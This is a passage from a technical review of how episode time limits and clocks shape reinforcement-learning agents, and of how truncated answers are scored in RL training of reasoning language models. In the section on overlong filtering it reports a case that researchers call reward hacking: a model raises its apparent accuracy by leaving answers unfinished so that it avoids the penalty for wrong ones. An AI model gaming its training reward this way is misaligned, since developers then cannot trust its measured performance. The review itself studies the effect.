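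The first study's results are therefore weak evidence that PPO in general picks up false cues. But Suau designed the grids to expose the problem and draws no conclusions about larger tasks.

### A clock that makes up for missing memory

To answer the first question, we hold the whole state of the world fixed, including the parts the agent can't see. A clock that fails this test can still be useful to an agent that sees only part of that state.

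Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid. The agent sees only a patch of cells in front of it. The episode stops after 32 steps, and picking up the ball at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/32. An agent with a recurrent network succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without memory. But a memory-free network as large as the recurrent one came within 3.3 points of it on 64 maps that neither had seen, once it also received the step count. Without the step count, the extra size made no measurable difference. The 25-point gap was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the task requires memory.

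Reveron-Fonseca attributes the importance of time to the fixed limit and the shrinking reward. That explanation seems incomplete. Every delay lowers the reward, so an agent that knew where the ball was should take the shortest route whether it was at step 3 or step 25.

The step count could help in two other ways. It improves the value estimates, because the ball is worth about 0.92 at step 3 and only 0.30 at step 25. It also lets an agent without memory vary its search instead of making the same choice whenever it sees the same empty patch. For example, the agent can turn around during the first few steps and then walk on. Here the clock stands in for a memory of where the agent has looked, much as it did in Sinha and colleagues' row of identical-looking cells. This works on new maps too, so removing the clock would hurt performance.

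A designer who wants only the better value estimates could give the time to the value function but not to the policy, since algorithms of this type need the value function only during training. Reveron-Fonseca gave it to both, so the results don't show which benefit mattered.

### Changing the clock to see what an agent has learned

A designer can answer the two questions without training an agent, but finding out what a particular agent has learned requires an experiment. The most direct experiment is to change the agent's clock.

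In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested whether robot policies relied on elapsed time. The policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. In one task, a simulated robot has to move a cube to a target a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 images sampled evenly from the episode so far, each with a time stamp. When they multiplied the time stamps by 1.5 without changing the images, successes fell from 47 to 18 out of 50, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. When they halved the time stamps, the robot moved the cube more times than it was supposed to.

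The demonstrations moved at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions in 89% of cases. The cue fails when something delays the robot. Two five-second pauses cut its successes from 47 to 16. When the robot still paused but its memory omitted the pauses, its successes returned to within three of the original 47.

*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* reports a similar intervention with the opposite moral.

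That work (2026) used tasks in which a robot has to release a button or enter a passage within a set window of time. When the researchers halved the time intervals they fed to the policy, the robot acted later, and when they doubled them, it acted earlier. Time was a legitimate cue here because the tasks require acting at the right moment. Changing the intervals shows whether a policy uses time, but judging whether it should requires looking at the task.

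A full test has to change the real time and the displayed time separately. In Last Moment, a good agent with five steps left will jump and lose 3 points if its clock shows one. The false clock causes that loss. It would be a flaw in the agent if it failed to adapt when the real deadline and the clock moved together.

In a simulator, researchers could save states from many points in an episode, restore each one with several different clock readings, and record how often the agent's action changes and how much the change reduces reward. In Watch the Time, they could place the agent in the cell it normally reaches at step 6 and set the clock to 3. If it makes its usual move for step 3, it is following the clock.

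The second part of the test is to change the limit. Suppose an agent trained with a limit of 300 steps can see the remaining time, and the researchers shorten the limit to 150:

| What the agent has learned | Only the clock changes, where the best action doesn't depend on time | The real limit drops to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| To respond to a deadline | Little or no change | It moves its final behaviour to the new end |
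| To respond to the state alone | No change | No change |
| To follow a schedule tied to the clock | It makes the move scheduled for the displayed time | It starts halfway through its schedule |

Shortening the limit is easier to interpret than lengthening it. If the limit were raised to 600 steps, the clock would start at a number the agent had never seen, and the agent might fail for that reason alone. Atrey and colleagues similarly warn that interventions can accidentally change something else that matters. They also note that repeated interventions work poorly on agents with memory, which may react to the earlier changes.

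Researchers can also vary the limit during training. If the agent sees the remaining time, it will reach the same place with different amounts of time left, so the clock no longer predicts position well but still shows a real deadline. Varying the limit doesn't help if the agent sees elapsed time, because every episode still begins at step 0 in the same place, and a memorised schedule works as well as before until the episode stops. To break the link between elapsed time and position, researchers need to vary the starting states, add random disturbances or start the clock from a random number.

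An agent may keep relying on elapsed time even after training on data in which time doesn't match progress. Zhang and An added pauses to the training data to break that match, but the robot still stopped early after a pause, and it became worse at counting when there was no pause.

Small differences in such tests are weak evidence. Zhang and An ran one condition twice and got different outcomes in 8 of 50 episodes. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in success takes about ten training seeds per method when both methods use the same seeds. If researchers record only whether each agent "acquired" the task, they need about a hundred seeds.

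## Whether hiding the clock keeps time from the agent

Covering a timer or leaving the step count out of the input hides the time from an agent only if the agent can't recover it another way. The scenery may show how much of a level is left, and the agent may track time in its memory or through its movements.

### Two levels with the same opening

The argument about scenery comes from *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021), which uses Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. In one game, Ninja, the goal is always somewhere to the right, and the agent earns 10 points for reaching it and nothing otherwise. Raileanu and Fergus compare two Ninja levels that open on the same scene in different colours. A standard PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50.

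The best first action in both levels is to move right, but the opening scene has a lower value in the longer level because the reward is further away. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value is about 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 points in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. The agent sees only part of the level, so it can't tell the level's length from the layout. To predict both values correctly, it has to recognise the level, which it can do from the background. The background also shifts slightly as the agent moves through a level, so it can show how many steps remain.

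Agents that learn from images usually use a single network to produce both a policy and a value estimate. Most of its layers turn the image into features, and two small output layers use those features, one for each output. If the background colour helps to predict value, it becomes part of the features that the policy uses. The same colour doesn't predict value in a new level, so a policy that depends on it may fail there. The same thing could have happened with the timer in Sonic, which may help an agent predict value even if no action depends on it.

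A gap of 0.25 points would have little effect by itself on what the network learns. But levels also differ in how often the agent fails them, which affects the expected return much more. A level that the agent completes 60% of the time has an expected return of roughly 6 points. So when the network learns to estimate value from the scenery, some of what it learns is the level's difficulty, not the time left.

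### Taking the time out of the policy's features

Raileanu and Fergus start by giving the policy and the value function separate networks. They argue that this isn't enough, because the policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy. They cite earlier work in which agents with fully separate networks made no visible progress on many Procgen games. But in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that PPO with separate networks did better on both training and new levels, and that it outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

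The next step is to have the policy network predict something other than value, so that it still has a dense signal to learn from. Raileanu and Fergus chose the advantage, which PPO already uses to adjust its policy:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q assumes that the agent follows its usual policy after taking action a. Suppose a Ninja agent that otherwise plays perfectly stands still for one step. It reaches the goal one step later, so Q is 0.999 times V, and the advantage is −0.00976 in the short level and −0.00951 in the long one. V differs by 0.25 points between the levels, but the advantage differs by only 0.00025, so recognising the level would barely improve a network's predictions of this advantage.

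A fatal mistake is an exception because it loses the state's entire value. Its advantage is −9.76 in one level and −9.51 in the other, so the full gap of 0.25 points returns.

The resulting algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), computes advantage estimates from the value network's outputs with the GAE formula. It uses these estimates to improve the policy, and also trains the policy network to predict them.

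The last step adds a discriminator, a small network that tries to work out the order of events. It receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first one came earlier. The discriminator trains to get this right. The encoder, the part of the policy network that produces the features, trains to defeat it by minimising

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

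which is lowest when D is ½ and the discriminator can only guess. If the features revealed how many steps were left, putting two observations in order would be easy. Features that always defeat the discriminator therefore can't contain that number. The value network doesn't face the discriminator and can use any clue it finds. Raileanu and Fergus call the full method Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC).

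The discriminator also penalises legitimate signs of progress, such as whether the agent has already picked up a key. Raileanu and Fergus accept that the method won't suit every problem. They expect it to help most in tasks where the agent sees only part of the environment, there is a set of goals and episodes vary in length. In Queue of Cars, where the driver should take more risks as time runs out, the method would remove information that the policy needs.

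### How much each step helped

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and tested them on new levels. The scores below are averages over ten runs, scaled so that PPO scores 100:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (PPG) | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| Separate networks and advantage prediction (DAAC) | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| The same with the discriminator (IDAAC) | 132.2 | 163.7 |

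Phasic policy gradient (PPG) also uses separate networks, but at intervals it trains the policy network to predict values. It did better than DAAC on the training levels and worse on new ones. This would be expected if predicting values ties a policy to the levels it has seen, though the two methods also differ in other ways. In a closer comparison, a variant of DAAC kept the separate networks but had the policy network predict value instead of the advantage. It did worse than DAAC on new levels in most games.

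The discriminator is the step that most directly removes time from the policy's features, but it has the least evidence behind it. Adding it raised the score by only 1.4 points, while the standard deviation between runs was about 6. With ten runs per method, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the discriminator may have contributed nothing. The researchers also tried six weights for it and selected the lowest.

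There is better evidence that value estimates encode the time. Raileanu and Fergus plotted the predicted value at each step of a Ninja level. For a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, the prediction rose almost linearly with the step count, as the true value does when γ is so close to 1, but for one trained on 10,000 levels there was no such trend. This difference on the same level suggests that the first agent had memorised the level's length. The rise alone would be weak evidence, because any agent that could see its progress would predict higher values near the goal. DAAC's value estimate rose in the same way after training on 200 levels, but its predicted advantage showed no clear dependence on the step.

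They also report that, in most games, PPO agents with larger value errors scored better on new levels. This is weaker evidence because the agents had trained on different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. Training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and also helps an agent score better on new levels, so the correlation would appear even if accurate values did no harm.

In the most direct check, Raileanu and Fergus changed only the background, giving each of 1,000 observations ten new ones and measuring how much the networks' features and action probabilities changed. The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods. Raileanu and Fergus consider the action-probability measure unreliable because several Procgen buttons do the same thing, so two policies can assign different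 probabilities and still play identically. The check therefore doesn't prove that the background was driving PPO's actions.

Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate networks by measuring how much information the features carry about which level the agent is in. With separate networks, PPO's policy features carried 20% less of this information than shared features, and its value features carried 35% more. This supports the claim that value estimates need level-specific information and policies mostly don't. Adding advantage prediction to the policy network didn't noticeably change performance, so the case for separating the networks is stronger than the case for predicting the advantage.

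### The advantage as a weight on each lesson

Suau recommends the advantage for a different reason. An algorithm such as PPO makes an action more or less likely after each attempt, and it needs a weight that sets how far to move and in which direction. Suau compares using the return Q as the weight with using the advantage. If Φ(s) stands for the variables the agent keeps, the advantage can be written as

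$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr)$$

Here P is how often this exact state and action occur among the cases that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average return in the other cases. Common cases get less weight and rare ones more, which counteracts policy confounding.

In the corridor with a key and a door, trying the door without the key earns nothing, so the agent learns nothing from that attempt when the return is the weight. When the advantage is the weight, the failed attempt counts more than twice as much as a successful one (−0.695 against 0.305), even if the agent moves at random. On the three grids from *Bad Habits*, PPO agents trained with returns did poorly once something forced them off their usual route. Larger batches partly made up for using returns in two of the grids but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

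Suau's result doesn't explain DAAC's gains, because PPO and DAAC both weight their updates by the advantage. DAAC differs in having the policy network predict the advantage as well. Suau's mechanism also depends on the rare cases occurring during training. In Watch the Time, an agent that follows the step count would get a strong correction if something pushed it back a cell during training. If nothing ever does, there is no failed attempt for the advantage to weight, and following the step count keeps working.

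### Agents that keep their own time

An agent can also track time without cues from the scenery. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, adapted a test that neuroscientists use on people and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by moving its gaze. A red flash appears, followed 10 to 100 frames later by a yellow one. The agent must wait equally long after the yellow flash before looking at a target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval between the flashes.

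One agent had a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network. It performed almost perfectly and also handled intervals it had never trained on. The agent had in effect built a counter, with activity in its memory rising steadily between the flashes and falling after the second one, back to its starting level when the same time had passed. It learned equally well when the researchers fixed the LSTM's weights at random values and trained only the rest of the network, so the LSTM itself needed no training to support timing.

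The other agent had no memory, yet it also learned the task, although more slowly and less accurately. It kept time by moving its gaze. After the red flash, its gaze began to follow a fixed path across the screen, and its position on the path showed how much time had passed. When the yellow flash appeared, its gaze switched to another path, which brought it to the target at about the right moment. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after the way some animals leave information in their surroundings for others to use, except that the agent leaves the information for itself.

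Hiding the clock can't stop the agent from inferring the time from its position, because the agent needs to see its position, just as a robot may need to see how far it has run.

In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's internal clock depends on what it sees. Their agent, which also had an LSTM, watched a video one frame at a time and had to press a button on every fourth frame. It earned 1 point for each correct press and lost 1 for a wrong or missed one. After training, much of the activity in its memory rose and fell in a four-frame cycle.

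The researchers then tested the trained agent on videos it had never seen. It scored 5.00 out of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames. But when they trained new agents on blank, unchanging or random video, none learned the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that an agent needs coherent images to develop a sense of time but not to use it. The training result is tentative because they trained only one agent on each kind of video, for the same number of steps as the original, and the new agents may have needed longer. The test result is enough to show that removing visual cues from a trained agent need not remove its sense of time.

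These internal clocks have limits. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj, 2025) reports that agents with an ordinary LSTM learned well only over a limited range of durations, unlike agents with a memory designed to treat short and long intervals alike.

### An oven with an invisible timer

The two timing studies discussed so far rewarded agents for keeping time. A designer who hides a clock also needs to know whether an agent will keep time when it doesn't have to. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cooking tasks that includes such a case. The agent puts an onion in an oven, which starts an invisible timer. After a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 24 depending on the version, the agent can take out the soup and deliver it for 1 point. It sees the kitchen, its own position, what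 it is carrying and whether the oven is on, but nothing that shows the time.

Trying the oven too early carries no penalty, so the agent can keep trying until the soup comes out. To detect whether the agent instead times its attempts, Pednekar and colleagues record the "first oven check", the step at which the agent begins an unbroken run of attempts that ends with the soup. If the soup takes 12 steps, an agent that tries from the start scores 0, and one that waits for ten steps before trying continuously scores 10. A score near 12 suggests that the agent has learned roughly how long the soup takes.

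The study compared three kinds of agent. One used a convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes the current image and has no memory. The second added an LSTM, and the third added a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a simpler memory network modelled more closely on biological neurons. The agents also faced two harder tasks. In one, they had to take the soup out at exactly the right step to earn the full reward. In the other, the oven signalled when the soup was ready, and the agent had to choose between two delivery counters based on whether the oven had been on for a short or long time.

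| Agent | First oven check | Taking soup out at the exact step | Runs that told short from long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Near 0 | Succeeded in one run | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 125 or 256 units | Late, fairly close to the target | Succeeded | 100% and 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 125 or 256 units | Late, but further from the target | Failed | 75.0% and 93.8% |

The percentages in the last column count only runs in which the agent had learned to deliver soup.

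The agents with memory therefore seem to have kept time even when they had no need to. But the first-oven-check measure ignores any attempt that the agent breaks off, so an agent that tried the oven on every other step would score close to the target without any sense of time. Pednekar and colleagues also count the different sequences of moves that each agent makes while waiting. They read a large number as a sign of internal timing, since an agent that timed itself by a fixed routine would repeat the same moves. However, an agent that tried the oven haphazardly would produce many sequences too. In the agents with larger memories, the first check came later when the soup took longer, but haphazard checking would have the same effect.

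The harder tasks, which don't have this weakness, confirm that agents with memory can time the oven. The CNN's one success at exact timing fits what Deverett and colleagues found. An agent without memory may still be able to time an interval by moving around the kitchen when the reward depends on timing.

If the agents with memory did keep time in the first task, their value estimates may explain why. Because of discounting, a soup that will be ready in two steps is worth more than one ready in twenty, so predicting value requires knowing how long the oven has been on, even though choosing an action doesn't. These agents used one recurrent network for both the policy and the value function, so anything the network learned about elapsed time to predict value would also have been available to the policy. Raileanu and Fergus argue that the same happens with scenery.

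### Time for the value estimate but not the policy

One response is to give the time only to the value function. The trained agent no longer needs the value function, so it can run without a clock. The policy and the value function would have separate networks and share no features.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents an early version of this idea, a "horizon-aware" value function. The function predicts a rate of reward, multiplies it by the discounted time left and adds a second prediction that depends only on the state. The steady hopper earns 2 points a step, and with 100 steps remaining at γ = 0.99, the discounted time left is 63.4 steps. The product is 126.8, which equals the cut return. TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, performed better with this value function than with ordinary ones across the tasks tested. The function also compared favourably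 with simply adding time as an input to the value function.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) explains how a value function that lacks such information can mislead a policy. In its example, an easy and a hard level look identical. The better action earns 1 point in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 in the easy level and 0 in the hard one. A value function that can't distinguish the levels settles at about 0.6 as the policy improves. The worse action in the easy level then looks 0.3 points better than expected, and the better action in the hard level looks 0.4 points worse. These errors cancel on average, but the agent learns from one attempt at a time, and many of those attempts push it toward the worse action.

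Hiding the time creates the same problem. With ten steps left, the estimate for the steady hopper is still about 180 points, so whatever the robot does looks about 161 points worse than expected.

Liu and colleagues tested the remedy using level numbers instead of time. They gave the current level's number to the value function but not to the policy. On new Procgen levels, average scores rose by 21.2% with one design and 40.8% with another. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task, the return on new terrain rose from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and 190.4 with another. When they also gave the number to the policy, performance collapsed on both training and new terrain.

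Those results favour giving such information to the value function alone, but they don't show that the same is right for time. A policy has no good use for a level number, which is arbitrary and means nothing in a new level. But the remaining time means the same thing everywhere, and the policy needs it if the deadline is part of the task. In Last Moment, an agent whose policy has no clock can't wait and then jump on the fifth step, even if its value function is perfectly informed. If the time limit is only a training device, neither the policy nor the value function needs a clock.

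Separate networks may not completely isolate the policy from the value function. Garcin and colleagues found that PPO's policy features carried 37% more information about value with separate networks than with a shared one. This happened because the value function influenced the policy's updates and the policy led the agent to observations that contained more of this information, not because the policy network became better at extracting it. They report that this influence usually lowered performance. A value function with a clock might similarly steer the agent towards situations where the time is easy to infer.

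Comparing four agents would settle much of this: one with no clock, one with a clock only for the value function, one with a clock only for the policy, and one with a clock for both. All four would need separate policy and value networks, with the same sizes across agents. Researchers could train them on tasks with a real deadline, such as the 300-step Hopper, and on games where time only correlates with position, then test them with altered time limits and on new levels. If the agent with a clock only for the value function matched the agent with both on familiar levels and beat it on new ones, that would support hiding the clock from the policy. If it did worse when the deadline was real, the policy would need the clock too.

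A test on the *Chronocooked* agents would take fewer resources. Researchers could retrain them with separate policy and value networks and count every attempt to open the oven, including those the agent breaks off. If the agents then tried the oven straight away, their earlier waiting probably came from the value estimate. In either experiment, the researchers should also train a small network to predict the elapsed time from the policy's features, since an agent with memory may have learned to track time without the clock.

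## Whether the treatment of cut-off answers matters in language-model training

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, and they face the same choice about time limits whenever an answer runs too long. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the question plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Each answer is one episode, and the only reward comes at the end, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

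Reasoning models write out their working before answering, which can take a long time. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one family of models averages more than 10,000 tokens on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24). Developers therefore set a time limit during training by capping the length.

The model's input includes all the text so far, so under a fixed cap, situations with different numbers of tokens left never look identical. The cap therefore doesn't cause state aliasing as Hopper's limit does. But the model may count poorly, and unless someone tells it the cap, it can learn about the cap only from the rewards.

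### Scoring an unfinished answer as wrong

An answer that reaches the token limit usually contains no final result, so developers commonly give it the same reward as a wrong answer. This treats truncation as termination, even though the model might have reached the right result a few hundred tokens later.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

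$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose that of eight answers, three are right, one is wrong and four reach the cap. The right answers get an advantage of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77. Training then makes every token in the four unfinished answers less likely, including those in any sound reasoning.

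He et al. show that the expected reward is the chance that an answer finishes multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers, averaged over questions. A model can therefore increase its reward by finishing more often, even if its finished answers become less accurate. For example, a model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right scores 42%, but it would score 54% if it finished 90% and got 60% of those right.

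### Dropping the answer or penalising length gradually

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, proposed two remedies. The first, overlong filtering, drops unfinished answers from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. He and colleagues write two versions of this as

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} & \text{if } |y_i| \le T \\ 0 & \text{if } |y_i| > T \end{cases}$$

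where |y_i| is the length of the answer, T is the cap and R contains the rewards of either all the answers or only the finished ones. For the group of eight, the advantages are:

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as wrong | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Drop them, but count them in the average as zeros | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Drop them from the average too | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |

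DAPO's second remedy is a penalty that grows as the answer nears the cap:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Yu and colleagues set the cap L_max at 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone L_cache at 4,096, so the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens. They add it to a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that ends at the cap earns 0. The penalty discourages long answers but, like filtering, doesn't estimate what an unfinished answer would have earned.

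### Why dropping an answer is not bootstrapping

Partial-episode bootstrapping would provide that estimate. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, the value of an unfinished answer is its probability of ending correctly. If one unfinished answer has a 90% chance and another a 5% chance, bootstrapping would usually encourage the first and discourage the second. Filtering gives both an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from either.

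GRPO can't make this distinction because it has no way to evaluate a partial answer, only a group average for the whole question. If the developer used the average of the finished answers as the estimate for each unfinished one, every unfinished answer would have an advantage of 0, and the result would match the last row of the table apart from a common scale factor. Dropping unfinished answers in this way therefore amounts to guessing that they would have done as well as the average finished answer, rather than that none would have succeeded, which is the guess made by scoring them as wrong.

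The closest counterpart to partial-episode bootstrapping is *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, which has a value network. It generates text in windows of 8,000 tokens, updates the policy even if an answer is unfinished, and continues that answer in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens in total. At the end of a window, it assumes that the next token would leave the value unchanged, so V(s_l) = V(s_{l−1}). The last prediction error is then zero, and the earlier errors reflect how the estimated chance of success changed as the model wrote. The value network learns only from completed answers.

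This method scored 62 on AIME24, compared with 50 for DAPO. But VAPO, an earlier method that shares many of its settings, scored 60, so most of the lead over DAPO probably has other causes. The method's gain in speed was clearer, since it matched ordinary PPO in 60% less time.

Value networks don't always give good estimates. *TPPO* (2026), a different method despite the similar name, found that standard PPO value networks fail to track how an answer's expected reward changes from token to token. *VinePPO* (2024) replaces the value network by sampling several continuations of a partial answer and averaging their rewards. For an answer cut off at the cap, however, those continuations would have to run past the cap, using the computing time it is meant to save.

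Another option is to interrupt long reasoning and make the model answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this by inserting a sentence that begins "Okay, time is up", after which the model gives its final answer. The reward is then based on an actual answer, but it measures the value of stopping at that point rather than of continuing. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, replacing the interruption with a length penalty didn't improve results.

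### Evidence for and against filtering

Yu and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters and measured its average score over 32 attempts at AIME24. The model scored 30 with plain GRPO and 36 with filtering added. A change that encouraged exploration raised the score to 38, the length penalty raised it to 41, and two further changes raised it to 50. Because they added each technique to the earlier ones, the gains might differ in another order.

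Chance could also explain some of the smaller gains. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for a 32-attempt average on AIME24. The six-point gain from filtering is well above that, but the three-point gain from the penalty is less certain. Neither comparison accounts for differences between training runs.

He and colleagues found no lasting benefit from filtering out cut-off answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with answers capped at 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of answers reached the cap at first. Over the first 100 steps, total accuracy rose while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply, so the early improvement came from finishing more often.

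They then compared the three treatments in the table. When they dropped unfinished answers from the average too, accuracy among finished answers rose, but total accuracy fell and more answers exceeded the cap. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits the scoring rule. In the last row of the table, a wrong answer gets −1.73 and an answer that never finishes gets 0, so the model may be avoiding the penalty for wrong answers by not finishing.

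With a cap of 32,000 tokens at test time, all three versions were equally accurate. Scoring unfinished answers as wrong also shortened the model's average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy. When He and colleagues raised the training cap in later stages, both answer length and accuracy increased, so they decided not to use filtering.

Two other studies varied the cap. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested filtering separately from other techniques on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, with caps of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. At the highest cap, many of the unfinished answers repeated themselves or showed no sign of ending.

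*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four stages with rising caps and compared filtering with a negative reward at each stage. Both versions of a stage started from the same model. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of answers initially exceeded the cap, and filtering clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and almost absent at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering did better on both mathematics and LiveCodeBench, a programming test:

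| Final-stage training | Test cap | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without filtering | 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With filtering | 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without filtering | 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

Filtering lowers the mathematics scores only slightly. Each AIME score is an average over 64 attempts, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on AIME24, so chance could explain a gap of 1.2 points. The mathematics gaps also shrink when the length cap in testing is doubled, which suggests that filtering had left the model writing longer answers that didn't always fit under the original cap. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming test doesn't shrink, so length alone can't explain it.

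### What the unfinished answers would have been worth

Much of the disagreement makes sense if unfinished answers are more likely to be heading toward a correct result under a short cap than under a long one. At 8,000 tokens, the cap interrupts a lot of reasoning that would have reached the right result, so scoring it as wrong is often a mistake. At 32,000, many of the answers still unfinished would not have reached the right result even with more tokens, and a score of zero is close to their true value. Filtering them out then removes an appropriate penalty.

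*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) supports the second half of this explanation, because most answers that exceeded 32,000 tokens in its tests also exceeded 64,000. But some long answers do succeed, as every score in the table above rises by 0.6 to 2.2 points when the test cap doubles.

The share of answers left unfinished also matters. If 40% exceed the cap and half of those would have been right, 20% of all rewards are wrong. If 5% exceed it and 10% of those would have been right, 0.5% of rewards are wrong.

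This doesn't explain why He and colleagues found no benefit at 8,000 tokens when the other two studies did, and it doesn't fully explain DAPO's six-point gain under a much longer cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used fairly easy questions at the 8,000-token stage, so its unfinished answers may have had better prospects. The starting models and other training settings also differed. For DAPO, Yu and colleagues report that filtering made training considerably more stable, which may have helped their plain GRPO baseline for reasons unrelated to the value of unfinished answers.

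Researchers could test the explanation directly by taking a random sample of the answers cut off at each cap, letting them continue, and counting how many turn out right.

### A real budget or a habit left by training

By the two-question test, a short answer is a sensible response if the limit will also apply when people use the model. Users may pay by the token or need a quick reply. In that case, giving no reward to an answer that exceeds the limit is part of the task's definition. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) deliberately uses the reward

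$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } |y| \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where τ is the length limit. In effect, this is the scoring rule that overlong filtering was meant to correct.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used the same rule to shorten answers by more than 70% without losing accuracy. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor optimisation rather than the rule itself. In one of their training runs, however, answers shrank more than the rule required, settling at about 2,000 tokens under a 4,000-token limit.

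They traced this to the mix of questions. Early in training, all 16 answers to nearly half the questions received no reward, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 answers were right for almost 40% of questions, which tended to be easy and have short answers. When the researchers replaced both kinds of question with others, answers shortened at first and then grew to use the available budget. Stopping at 2,000 tokens was therefore an artefact of the training, since the limit only gave a reason to finish by 4,000.

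A model trained with a length limit can also keep giving short answers after the limit is removed. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics with different caps on answer length, then tested them all with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Raising the training cap above 256 tokens did not clearly improve accuracy on problems like those in training, but accuracy on different kinds of problem kept rising with the training cap. With a small cap, answers suddenly became shorter during training, and the model eventually answered with little reasoning.

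He and colleagues' model also wrote shorter answers after training with a short cap, but it kept its accuracy on competition mathematics. That looks more like cutting unnecessary reasoning. But the model was trained on similar problems, so the result doesn't show whether the shorter reasoning would be enough on other kinds of problems.

Filtering out unfinished answers doesn't remove all the pressure towards brevity, because only an answer short enough to finish can earn a reward. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) discarded unfinished answers under a cap of 16,000 tokens, and its model still wrote noticeably longer answers once the cap rose to 32,000. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with a cap of 1,024 tokens did most of its reasoning in under 256, while one trained with a cap of 2,048 spread its answers across the full range.

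Raising the cap can also slow training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that moving from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved final performance. He et al. saved about 100 hours of training by starting at 8,000 tokens and moving to 16,000, and reached about the same AIME24 score as training at 16,000 throughout.

### Telling the model its budget

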